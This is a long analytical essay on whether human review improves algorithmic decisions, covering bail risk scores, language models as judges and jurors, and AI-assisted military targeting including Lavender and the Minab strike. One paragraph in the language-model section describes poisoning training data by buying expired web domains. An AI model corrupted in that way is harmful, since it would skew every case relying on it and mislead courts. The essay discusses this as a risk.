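A high-risk label can predict reoffending equally well in two groups even when people in one group who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to receive it. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) found this pattern in a tool the Center built for research. The tool's overall accuracy was similar across races, but it was more likely to mislabel Black defendants as high-risk. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2021) cites a similar result for the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used bail score. Among people who did not reoffend, Black people were twice as likely as white people to have been classified as high-risk.

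Keeping a judge involved doesn't necessarily fix the racial disparity. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) measure discrimination as the difference in how often a judge releases white and Black defendants with the same underlying risk. Angelova and colleagues applied that measure to their 62 judges and found that about a third produced smaller racial gaps than the score did. More accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so there was no general trade-off between accuracy and fairness, at least in this city.

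### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomised whether the judge saw a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment. A court employee numbered arrests in the order they came in, and the judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. The score uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. A formula turns it into a recommendation either to release the person on a signature or to require cash bail. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the defence lawyer sometimes described the person's job and family, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020).

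*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used the trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone. To see how the first two are compared, suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 people, 800 of whom would behave if released on a signature. If the judge releases 650 of those 800 without the score and 630 with it, the score has led to 20 more unnecessary bail orders. In practice nobody knows how many would behave, but randomisation makes the number about the same in both halves, so it cancels out.

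In 1,891 cases, showing the judge the score raised agreement with its recommendation from about 70% to 76%. The proportion of people who had to pay cash bail stayed at around 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's errors, whether they measured errors by missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

Nobody in the trial was released or held on the score alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range of possible results for using it that way. The score alone would still clearly have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it. Whether that makes it worse overall depends on how bad unnecessary bail is compared with a mistaken release. For missed court dates, the evidence favoured the judge if unnecessary bail was at least 1.63 times as bad. For violent crime, it favoured the judge even if unnecessary bail was only 0.35 times as bad.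 The evidence didn't favour the score at any of the weights the researchers tried, which ranged from 0.01 to 100.

This study and the one from the mid-Atlantic city tested different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. In the Dane County cases where the judge didn't see the score, the judge imposed cash bail on 25% of people, while following the score's recommendations would have meant imposing it on 36%. A rule that requires bail more often will usually require it from more people who would have behaved, even if it ranks people well by risk. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by matching release rates. Dane County shouldn't have adopted the score's recommendations as they stood, but it might have done better with the same score and a higher threshold for bail.

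The judges also had different information. In the mid-Atlantic city, they usually decided from a written report before hearing from the defendant or a lawyer, and the video hearing that followed lasted less than five minutes. The report included facts that the score left out, such as a detailed description of the charges. The Dane County judge had the police account and sometimes the defence lawyer's. If that explains the difference, a human check on bail is more useful where the court gives the judge time and evidence.

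The Dane County results are interim and cover about 40% of the cases in the trial. A judge who sees scores in half of the cases may also start to think about the other half differently, which would hide some of the score's effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges to explore how such changes could distort the Dane County estimates. A second randomised trial of the same score, in Utah, may help. *Triage Score* (2026) uses its data to compare the same three arrangements. The researchers had all the information available to the judges, so it is more reasonable to estimate how the score would perform alone.

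Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the score's inputs to Llama3, a general-purpose language model, and prompted it to choose between release and cash bail. It was harsher than the judge too. But Llama3 is an old model by 2026 standards, and it wasn't given the police account, so its failure is weak evidence of how a current model would do with the full file.

### Recommendations and unequal overrides in Kentucky

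Kentucky shows that the way a court presents a risk score can matter as much as the score. Bail judges there already received defendants' risk levels when, in June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases just below and just above the cut-off for the recommendation, before and after the change. The recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in these borderline cases, although the risk calculation had not changed.

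Albright argues that judges followed the recommendation because it let them share the blame with whoever wrote it if a released defendant committed a crime. This differs from automation bias, because a judge may check the output properly, disagree with it, and still follow it to avoid the personal risk of departing from it. Warnings about automation bias won't remove that risk. If Albright is right, a legislature could influence judges more by protecting those who depart from a recommendation for good reasons.

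Albright (2024), an earlier version of the study, found that lenient recommendations helped white defendants more than Black defendants with identical risk scores, mainly because judges who served areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow them. A racial gap can therefore widen even if each judge treats the two groups alike. This finding should carry less weight than the main result because the abstract of the 2025 version no longer mentions it. Other research from 2019, reported by The Intercept (2020), did find that Kentucky judges overrode moderate risk scores to impose cash bail more often for Black defendants.

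Overrides also kept the reform from achieving its aim. Kentucky's release rate rose by only 4 percentage points, when it would have risen by 37 if judges had followed the score, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018). The median judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time. Between 2013 and 2017, the state introduced a program that released some defendants automatically, without the judge's decision that every case had previously required. Albright (2025) studied this program separately.

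### Sentencing and its several goals

In most of these studies, a bail judge has one legal goal, which is to release as many people as possible without too much misconduct. A sentencing judge also has to consider what the offender deserves, what will deter others, and whether prison will make the person worse. Angelova and colleagues limited their method to bail for this reason. A sentencing judge who gives a short sentence to someone with a high risk score may have predicted badly, or may have predicted well and decided that something else mattered more.

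Virginia gave judges risk scores for some people convicted of felonies. The state had explicitly told judges that the scores were meant to lower the prison population, according to an abstract of a talk by Stevenson at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but with no detectable reduction in imprisonment or gain in public safety. Defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

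In the 2019 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges systematically departed from the recommendations by being lenient to young defendants, despite their high risk of reoffending. Youth raises a risk score because young people are arrested more often. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, since a 19-year-old is less mature and arguably less to blame. If judges had followed the recommendations strictly, the biggest change would have been relatively more prison for people under 23.

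Someone who cares only about reoffending would count those lenient sentences as errors, while someone who thinks young people deserve less punishment would count them as corrections to a score that left out something that matters under the law. More data can't settle this disagreement, but a legislature could by deciding how much youth should count. It could then test whether judges or software apply that decision more faithfully.

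According to Stevenson and Doleac, the judges also used the scores less over time, so a trial that ended after a year might have exaggerated the long-term effect. Dyevre (2026) reviews the research in *Man and Machine* and concludes that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. That weakens the claim that judges already defer to machines. In these studies, judges often disagreed with the software, and a large part of the problem was which cases they chose to disagree in.

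### How much judges disagree with one another

Judges often disagree with one another. If they agreed, people might object less to their errors, even if judges are no more accurate than software. In the mid-Atlantic city, some judges released just over 70% of defendants while others released more than 95%, although chance largely determined which judge each defendant saw. Defendants' misconduct also differed among judges with the same release rate. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights notes that the chance of having to pay cash bail in Kentucky varies widely from place to place.

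The best-known evidence of erratic judging is unreliable. In 2011, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported that Israeli parole judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none just before a meal break, and that the rate recovered afterwards. Many people attributed the drop to hunger, but Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied that the order of cases wasn't random. Prisoners without a lawyer, who usually lose, tended to come at the end of a session. Andreas Glöckner later used simulations to show that scheduling could explain part of the drop. Granting parole takes longer than refusing it, so a judge who avoids starting a long case right before a break will refuse more of the last requests.

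Hunger might still have a small effect on rulings, but this study is not a sound basis for a law. The evidence from bail is much stronger because the researchers checked that similar defendants went to different judges. It also points to a more useful remedy, since meal breaks won't help a judge who consistently detains the wrong people.

### Language models as judges

Unlike risk scores, which predict behaviour, a language model can read a legal argument and write a judgment. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The earlier experimenters had adapted it from a real war crimes case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to a summary that Posner and Saran had another model draft. They varied whether the appeal portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether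 the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant didn't. The human judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the same experiment decided more like GPT-4o than like the judges. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to decide more like a judge, without success. Only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions of the case, so the experiment can't measure precisely how much sympathy matters. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and may respond differently.

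A *Washington Post* column said the result could show either that human judges are fallible or that they are wise, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*. The experimenters intended the sympathetic details to be legally irrelevant. If the details were irrelevant, a judge influenced by them made a mistake, and an unsympathetic defendant with an identical case would fare worse as a result.

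In the judges' defense, sympathy can be a sign that a rule is producing an unjust result. The judges who set precedents couldn't foresee every later case, and courts have often improved the law by refusing to extend an old rule to new facts. A model that always follows precedent would never do this, and if it replaced every judge, only legislatures would change the law.

That argument works better for some courts than for others. A trial judge who ignores a binding precedent makes the law unpredictable and will probably be reversed, whereas a supreme court exists partly to reconsider precedents. Whether the judge gives the reason openly also matters. If a judge writes that the old rule shouldn't apply to a soldier acting under threat, others can examine that argument and apply it to the next soldier. A judge who likes the defendant and finds a technical reason to acquit has helped only that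 defendant. Following precedent more closely is therefore usually better judging in routine cases under settled law, but it isn't good evidence that a model would be better at hard appeals.

A later study, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, compared the sentences that 123 retired judges and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. The researchers measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, since nobody knows the correct sentence for an invented crime.

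Lower variation is an advantage, because two people who did the same thing shouldn't get very different sentences. But consistent sentences can still be wrong, as they would be if software gave everyone ten years. The average sentence is a reasonable benchmark if judges' mistakes are random and cancel out. If most of the judges are too lenient about rape, the average will be too lenient as well, and a model that matched it would get a perfect score for repeating their mistake. Tests in which a model predicts how real cases ended have the same weakness, and *Judge Dread?*, a July 2026 overview from the Law Society of Ireland, lists them among the common ways to study judicial AI.

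Models can be both consistent and biased. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* tested GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as jurors in sexual assault cases. The models varied less than human jurors and needed more persuasion to convict, but they showed the same psychological biases. A jury of twelve people may balance out some biases when its members are biased in different ways, but twelve copies of one model would mostly agree with each other.

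Using one model in every court would also give attackers a single target. At a Harvard Law School panel, one speaker cited research by Google computer scientists on planting false information in the data that models learn from. An attacker could do this for as little as $60 by buying expired web domains that the training data still draws on. A litigant who corrupted a model could affect every case on the same point, whereas bribing a judge affects only that judge's cases. A judge reviewing the model's output might see nothing unusual in it.

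Posner doesn't expect models to replace judges soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. The experiments so far support him, though more because they leave out part of a judge's work than because the models did badly. They used a handful of invented or simplified cases with the facts already settled, while real judges spend much of their time working out what happened from witnesses who contradict each other.

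### Which court tasks have a right answer

Researchers can measure whether a human improves on a machine only if there is a right answer to compare them with. Such an answer is available for some of the work courts do.

| Task | What researchers can check | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Processing an undefended debt claim | Whether the sums, dates and names match the form | Whether the money is owed, unless the debtor objects |
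| Bail | Whether released defendants return to court or are rearrested | What a particular detained defendant would have done |
| Deciding guilt | Whether later evidence, such as DNA, contradicts the verdict | Who was guilty in most disputed cases |
| Sentencing | Reoffending after release, and differences between similar cases | What the offender deserved |
| Interpreting the law | Whether the decision follows binding precedent | Whether a court should change the precedent |

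Debt forms are the easiest to test, and a court could do so with a few hundred old files. Bail decisions are the next easiest, provided that cases are randomly assigned to judges or the judges who see the risk score are chosen at random. A verdict on guilt is either right or wrong, but courts rarely find out which after the trial. Known wrongful convictions are a poor sample because they come mostly from serious cases in which someone kept the evidence and others continued to investigate.

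In sentencing and legal interpretation, researchers can test parts of a decision, such as whether the judge predicted reoffending accurately, applied the right statute or treated two similar burglars alike. A machine might do better than the judge on all three, but that would not show that a five-year sentence was better than a three-year one.

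## What the evidence from strikes and air defence shows

No published trial compares strikes that humans approved with strikes that machines carried out alone. Wisconsin's bail trial randomised which cases came with a risk score, but no army is known to have done anything similar with targets. The evidence comes from accident inquiries, journalists' interviews and experiments. It suggests that human approval does little when the approver has only the machine's information or only a few seconds to decide, and that waiting for approval can be fatal in air defence. People have done best when they had another source of information and could safely wait.

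### What armies don't count

An army can't apply the break-even test to its strikes without knowing how many of its targets were wrong, and it often doesn't find out. The US-led coalition against Islamic State has acknowledged killing about 1,400 civilians in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, estimates that the coalition killed at least 8,000.

Refusals are even harder to count, because when an officer correctly stops a strike, nobody dies and no inquiry follows. Accident inquiries therefore cover only cases where the human check failed, so they can explain how it fails but not how often.

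O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, and that this matters more than the choice between human and machine. An army that doesn't check can't tell whether its software is making things better or worse.

### Misreading the machine, trusting it, and doing without it

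Three well-documented accidents differ in what the people saw and how long they had.

| Accident | What the people saw | Time available | What they did with the machine's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | Correct data on a climbing airliner | Under four minutes for the captain | Misread it |
| Patriot battery and British Tornado, 2003 | A friendly jet that the system had labelled a missile | About a minute | Accepted it |
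| Kabul drone strike, 2021 | Live video of an aid worker's car | About eight hours | No machine had proposed the target |

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner as it climbed along a commercial route and picked up its civilian transponder code. But crew members told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, and one reported a military code. The captain ordered the crew to fire two missiles, which killed all 290 people on the airliner.

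The Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had recorded the flight correctly. It blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the crew expected an attack and unconsciously fitted the data to that expectation. The displays made the mistake easier to make because they didn't show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to compare successive altitude readings during a gun battle.

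Aegis might not have done better by itself. It had supplied the altitude and the code, but it hadn't identified the aircraft as an airliner, and an automatic mode set to attack anything approaching from Bandar Abbas could have fired too. David Carlson, commander of the nearby frigate USS *Sides*, was following the same aircraft and correctly decided that it was no threat, but he didn't intervene.

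On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both men on board. The system had misclassified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because the software's criteria for such missiles were very broad. The jet's identification transponder had probably failed as well. British investigators found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and no direct link to battalion headquarters. The crew had been trained to handle generic threats but not to spot false alarms.

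Ten days later, another Patriot battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, describes the accident in *Army of None* (2018). He writes that a commander ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution, believing that a human would still have to approve the shot, but the battery was in automatic mode and the missiles launched.

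The US Army reported that Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles during the invasion and hit them all. Adding the two friendly aircraft makes 11 targets, of which about 18% were wrong. If the system proposed no other targets, the break-even ratio was nine to two, or 4.5. Eleven cases are too few for a precise figure, and crews may have refused other targets in cases that were never published.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed to the number of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen at least once. Engineers had designed Patriot for heavy missile attacks, and operators were trained to trust its largely automatic procedure. That training made less sense in a war where nearly everything on the radar was friendly.

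Human error alone caused the mistaken US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members at the airport. US forces followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing that its driver was loading explosives for another bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker, and the containers he was loading probably held water. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

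The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. Commanders had intelligence about a white Toyota and interpreted each stop the driver made in that light. Eight hours of watching didn't correct this, because nobody in the strike team had the job of challenging the others' assumptions. Said recommended giving someone that job. When investigators replayed the video, they could see a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child would have been easy to miss at the time.

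The Kabul strike was part of a wider pattern of misidentification. CNA (2018), a research organisation that studies military operations for the US government, found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties from American operations in Afghanistan. Soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and a helicopter crew attacked a convoy carrying women and children. Troops also misidentified one another. During the main fighting in Iraq in 2003, friendly fire accounted for 17% of American casualties.

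CNA concludes that having a human make the decision to fire won't protect civilians by itself, and that human judgment does more good earlier in the process. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan changed how it planned operations, for example by watching an area long enough to learn what normal civilian activity looked like there. CNA found that the changes reduced civilian casualties without any apparent loss of military effectiveness. Nobody can say how much each change contributed, because the force made several at once, but the results support using human judgment before a crew is aiming at a target.

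None of this shows that a machine would have made fewer mistakes. CNA counts harmful errors, but a fair comparison would also need the number of times soldiers correctly held their fire. CNA recommends comparing the rates at which autonomous and ordinary weapons hit the wrong people. It argues that if the autonomous weapons did better, using them might count as one of the precautions the law of war requires.

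### Approving targets by the thousand

Officers who review targets proposed by software may have much less time than the team in Kabul did. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported on a system called Lavender in *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site *Local Call*. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza told him that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that early in the war, some officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man.

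According to Abraham's sources, the army checked a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. It sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people whose phone had once belonged to a militant. Nearly all of those people could be men, so checking the target's sex would miss most of the errors.

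An error rate of 10% gives a break-even ratio of 9. A reviewer who checks only whether the target is a woman could exceed that ratio, because the check would hardly ever reject a real militant, but the check would barely reduce the number of wrongful attacks. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name could review 180 in an hour. If a tenth of those names were wrong and the check caught one in 20 of the errors, about 17 of the 18 errors would still go through.

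Misidentifying targets was only part of the problem. Abraham's sources said that commanders allowed attacks on junior militants that would kill as many as 15 or 20 civilians, and that the army often struck targets at home with their families. Because humans set those limits, a flawless version of Lavender would not have changed them, and neither would a more careful officer who checked only whether the target was a militant.

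The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently examine whether each target is lawful. Both accounts could be partly true, because the military described its procedure and Abraham's sources described what happened under pressure. Those sources were six anonymous officers, who can't represent a whole army. But several independently described approval as a formality, which is what Villar predicts when software gives officers a finished target profile.

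Faster software makes this worse if commanders use the time it saves to attack more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many targets as possible. He warned that operators have very little time to confirm that each target is legitimate.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor counts 156 dead, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 182, according to Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*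 (2026) noted that walls had separated the school from the base for about a decade and that the school had its own website.

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets that day with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and suggests and ranks targets. People still had to vet and approve each target. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), which carried *Washington Post* reporting, reported that legal advisers review targets and a three-star commander usually signs off. It was unclear who had approved the school as a target.

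The inquiries have so far established more about human review than about AI. In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the strike was a war crime. It found that American forces hadn't updated their intelligence or confirmed that the building was a military objective, and had acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

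The Pentagon hadn't released its own findings by 26 November. Officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The public's information about AI's role therefore comes from current and former officials, most of them anonymous.

Most of these accounts begin with old data. The main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that some analysts had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database. Cohen reports that the databases also contained warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Senior commanders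 bypassed the warnings, for "expediency" according to two of his sources.

Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former officials blamed the people who built the target lists. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer comparison of satellite images, or just an internet search, could have revealed the school.

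These explanations are compatible. People failed to correct the record, Maven used it, and staff who thought the software would catch such errors had less reason to look for them. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. The reporting also does not establish what the approving officer saw or how long the officer spent on the target.

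If the officer saw only the database entry, they could hardly have caught the mistake. Removing the officer wouldn't have helped, since a machine working from the same entry would have attacked the same building. A reviewer with a recent photograph might have stopped the strike. Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have asked for such a photograph, but none reviewed the site. Their review wasn't mandatory, and Central Command had cut its team from ten people to one.

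The shortage of time was partly the United States' own choice, since it had decided when to start the war and the school wasn't moving. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets isn't the same as responding to an attack. The reasons for letting a ship's gun fire by itself therefore don't apply to a target like the school.

One possible remedy is to have software check the human reviewers' work. Palantir has reportedly changed its software so that it re-examines the intelligence on a target and flags inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. Some targeting experts have suggested automatic comparisons with public sources such as Google Maps, according to NDTV. A false alarm would only require another look at the site, so the software could be useful without being very accurate. But staff may then check less carefully.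 According to the officials, some at Central Command were already relying on Maven for a check that it didn't perform.

The military has also been slow to learn from the strike. Cohen reports that by early July nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike. Central Command had restricted access to interviews with the people involved, even though commanders still launching strikes could have used the information. A US official told Cohen that the separate investigation was meant to replace the usual review.

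### When waiting for a human fails

A ship under missile attack has little time to check a target. A missile flying just above the sea may stay below the ship's radar horizon until it is about 25 kilometres away. It then arrives in about 80 seconds if it flies at slightly less than the speed of sound, or about 25 seconds at three times the speed of sound. The crew must detect it, identify it and fire within that time, perhaps against several missiles at once.

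Many warships therefore carry weapons that can fire without approval. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for close defence, can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. The Aegis combat system also has an automatic mode, which fires at targets that meet conditions the crew set earlier. CNN reported that in January 2024 the destroyer USS *Gravely* used its Phalanx to destroy a missile fired from Yemen that had come within about a mile. At 600 miles an hour, the missile would have hit the ship about six seconds later.

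A defensive gun that a human must switch on is useless if nobody realises in time that an attack has begun. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, apparently by mistake. The ship's Phalanx gun was in standby mode and never fired, and 37 sailors died. Automatic mode wouldn't necessarily have saved them, because the crew made other mistakes and the gun might have missed.

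Automatic fire can also cause accidents. During the Gulf War in 1991, the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, strips of metal that confuse a missile's radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, the USS *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Some of its rounds hit the *Missouri*, but nobody died. Most captains would accept some risk of an accident like that to avoid being hit as the *Stark* was.

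CNA suggests introducing autonomous weapons first in places where civilians are rare or easy to identify, and gives air defence as an example. Air defence is too broad an example, because Flight 655 was an air-defence accident, and so was the loss of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in January 2020, when an Iranian missile crew mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and killed all 176 people on board. Automatic fire is safer for a ship because airliners don't fly just above the waves at nearly the speed of sound. A commander who limits the automatic mode to fast, very low objects excludes nearly all civilian aircraft, and can set that limit hours before an attack.

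Flight 752 also exposed a weakness in approval rules. Iranian investigators found that the crew had misaligned its radar, and that the operator failed to reach the command centre and then fired without the second person's approval that the procedure required. An Iranian commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide. If operators can fire without approval, they are most likely to do so under pressure, when the rule is also most likely to prevent a disaster.

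Jamming causes a different kind of delay, because the human may have time to decide but no way to send the decision to the weapon. Small attack drones in Ukraine normally send video to a pilot, who steers them by radio. Jamming often cuts the signal near the target. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target while the link still works, and software steers the drone for the rest of the flight.

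Good figures on the benefits of autonomy are scarce. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, estimated in 2025 that 60–80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington reported the same year that autonomous navigation could raise the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. An increase from 15% to 75% would cut the average number of drones needed per hit from about 6.7 to 1.3. Neither estimate comes from a controlled trial, and newer jammers and software may have changed the figures.

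Terminal guidance can raise the hit rate without reducing mistaken attacks. If the pilot marks a farmer's van by mistake, the drone is more likely to destroy it. Once the software takes over, the pilot can no longer stop the attack if a child runs into the road. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, so the period without control is short unless the software takes over much earlier.

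Terminal guidance can also meet a requirement for human approval, because the pilot has already chosen the target. The harder case is a drone that loses its signal before anyone has chosen a target and then searches for one by itself. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. Military Times also reported that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time. These figures don't measure how often software picks a civilian, but they make it risky to assume that software that can follow a target can also reliably find one.

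Armies can sometimes get around jamming without making drones autonomous. Russia and Ukraine both use drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and the pilot's commands and can't be jammed by radio. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break, but for short attacks it often lets the pilot stay in control throughout. An army that cites jamming as a reason to remove human approval should first have to explain why it can't keep the pilot in control.

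### Experiments on trust in military AI

Experiments can isolate the effect of a machine's advice in a way that accident inquiries can't. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a national security setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Participants made a first choice, and some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied how they described the adviser's competence.

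People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. People's trust in the AI also depended on how difficult the task was, how confident they were in themselves and how the adviser was described.

If officers behave the same way, a short course on AI could make a sceptic trust it too much. The experiment can't establish that, because Horowitz and Kahn measured people's existing knowledge rather than assigning some of them to take a course. People who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways, such as education. But the result fits the trial in Pakistan, where doctors trained in using AI still followed planted errors.

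The participants were ordinary adults with nothing at stake. An officer has training, rank and responsibility for the result, any of which might change how they treat a machine's advice. The nearest test is in *What is Human in Judgment?*, where West Point cadets, who are still training to be US Army officers, failed to follow correct advice almost as often as members of the public did. But cadets haven't seen a system work correctly for months in the field, and officers probably trust a system most after that experience.

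An army can't easily predict from these experiments whether a given officer will accept too many or too few of a system's recommendations, so it would have to test its own officers in realistic exercises.

### When people rightly refused

The best-known refusal to accept a machine's warning happened at a Soviet command post south of Moscow on 26 September 1983. A new satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He correctly reported that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently triggered it.

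Petrov later said he hadn't been certain. He doubted the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radars had detected nothing. The warning software used none of this information. He also had little to gain from confirming the warning quickly, since a false report of an attack could have contributed to a nuclear war.

Four years earlier, American officers had also benefited from a separate source of information. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air-defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack after someone had run a training scenario on the live system. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles, and concluded within minutes that the warning was false. They could overrule the computers without unusual insight because they could check with people using different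 instruments.

These refusals are good evidence that a human can stop a disastrous error, but weak evidence about how reliably humans do so. No Soviet or American nuclear attack ever came, so an officer who dismissed every warning would have been right each time. Petrov couldn't launch missiles himself, and his superiors might have rejected the warning if he had passed it on.

Petrov's reasoning also wouldn't help most air-defence crews. He doubted the warning because five missiles made little sense as the start of a nuclear war, but a single missile is a plausible attack on a ship. He could wait for the ground radars to confirm the warning, while the crew of the *Gravely* had only seconds left when the Phalanx fired.

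## What a human decision is for besides accuracy

Even if a court or an army proved that its software made fewer mistakes than its people, and that no reviewer could improve on it, a legislature might still want a human to decide. It might think the person judged or killed is owed a human decision, want someone to hold responsible, or want to keep people in a position to refuse an order. These aims don't depend on the break-even ratio. But most of them require a human at some point in the system, not in every case, and a reviewer who just approves what the software proposes achieves few of them.

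Huq (2020) argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* that humans already take part in automated decisions by designing the software, so people who demand a human decision are arguing about when a human should take part.

### Dignity

One objection to autonomous weapons is that a machine can't understand what it means to kill someone. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that this matters even if the machine is more accurate than a soldier. He wrote that each time force is in question, "a human being should decide afresh whether to cross that threshold". The ICRC said in 2018 that people who activate an autonomous weapon can't know its exact targets, so they arguably don't intend each particular attack.

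Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, rejects both arguments. He replies that the weapon only carries out targeting rules that people wrote, so a human has decided to kill. Armed forces have also used weapons for decades without choosing each target. A helicopter crew that drops a Mark 46 torpedo after a sonar contact is attacking any submarine within the torpedo's range, and soldiers who fire a barrage are attacking an area. If the ICRC's argument ruled out autonomous weapons, it would rule out these attacks too.

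Heller's examples show that the argument about intention covers more weapons than its supporters usually admit, but not that the older practices were right. The torpedo crew also knows much more about what it is likely to hit than a commander who sends a drone to search a town for a day, so the ICRC's concern is more serious for the drone.

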